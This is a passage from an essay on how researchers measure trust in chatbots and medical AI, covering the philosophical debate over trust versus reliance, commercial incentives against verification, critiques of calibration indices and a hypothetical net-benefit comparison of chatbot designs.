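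Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust medical AI. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by asking whether a failure would be a betrayal. An alarm clock that fails may annoy the people who rely on it, but it can't betray them. Joshua Hatherley applied this kind of distinction to medical AI in 2020 and argued that doctors and patients can rely on it but not trust it. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied that what people trust need not be human, and that relying on an AI without monitoring it is a form of trust.

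The dispute affects how to read a trust score. One statement in the German questionnaire was that the system is genuinely interested in travellers' welfare. Some people who agree may be thinking of those who built the system, but if Hatherley is right, people who mean the software are mistaken, and the questionnaire counts their mistake as a belief that supports trust. On the other side's definition, trusting a chatbot means relying on it without checking, so raising trust means reducing checks, which is an improvement only where the checks weren't needed.

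People sensibly trust many things they can't check themselves. Jaidka and Cai mention medicines and air travel, where regulation, licensing and audits support that trust. Chatbot users, however, mostly judge an answer by cues from the chatbot itself, such as how fluent and confident it sounds.

The companies that make chatbots also profit from use, through subscriptions or advertising, whether or not an answer is right. Checking an answer takes users away from the company's pages. In a tracking study of 900 US adults that Jaidka and Cai cite, people clicked a source inside an AI-generated search summary on only 1% of visits. That is bad for verification, but a company that measures success by time on its own pages has no reason to want more clicks. Errors can also cost companies money, as the Florida pastor's lawsuit might, but only if someone traces the harm to the chatbot.

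A commercial interest doesn't show that any particular study is biased. Greulich and colleagues work at universities, but they still treated customer loyalty as a goal.

### Scoring calibration instead

Strong and colleagues propose measuring three things together: how much people say they trust the AI, what they do with its advice, and whether they follow it more when it is right. They also want researchers to vary the error rate and the time pressure. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a similar combination, in which participants flag errors in an AI's reasoning and separately rate whether they would trust it with similar judgments. But participants who are asked to flag errors know there may be some, so they may look harder than they would at home.

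*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, a study of older Chinese adults, includes a "trust calibration index" that doesn't measure whether trust was warranted. The researchers subtract people's intention to verify an answer from their intention to rely on it, and treat a high score as a risk of overreliance. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer was right, so someone who sensibly accepts a correct answer without checking it appears to be at risk. The researchers also standardised both intentions within their sample, so the average score is always zero. The index can therefore compare groups, but it can't show whether the participants as a whole relied too much. They describe the index as exploratory and not validated.

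Researchers could combine acceptance and reliance in one score by counting everyone who is offered a chatbot, including those who never use it. In a hypothetical example, 100 people each have one question, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

| Design | People who use it | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Net benefit |
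|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming | 80 | 72 | 8 | −8 |
| Candid about doubt | 60 | 50 | 3 | +20 |

The charming design has higher acceptance but provides less benefit. If a wrong answer did only as much harm as a right one did good, the charming design would also have the higher net benefit, 64 compared with 47. Someone therefore has to decide how bad each error is, and a patient who dreads hospital may weigh a needless visit differently from her doctor.

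Collecting the data is harder still. If researchers study real conversations instead of mock-ups, they need doctors to mark the answers, and errors may be rare. To estimate within 10 percentage points how often people follow wrong answers, researchers need about 100 wrong answers. That takes about 2,000 answers from a chatbot that errs 5% of the time, or about 10,000 from one that errs 1% of the time. The company may replace the model before the doctors finish marking.

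Chat logs could supply the volume of data needed, but they rarely record what users do next. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine and he closes the app, the log looks the same whether he takes the tablet or phones a pharmacist.
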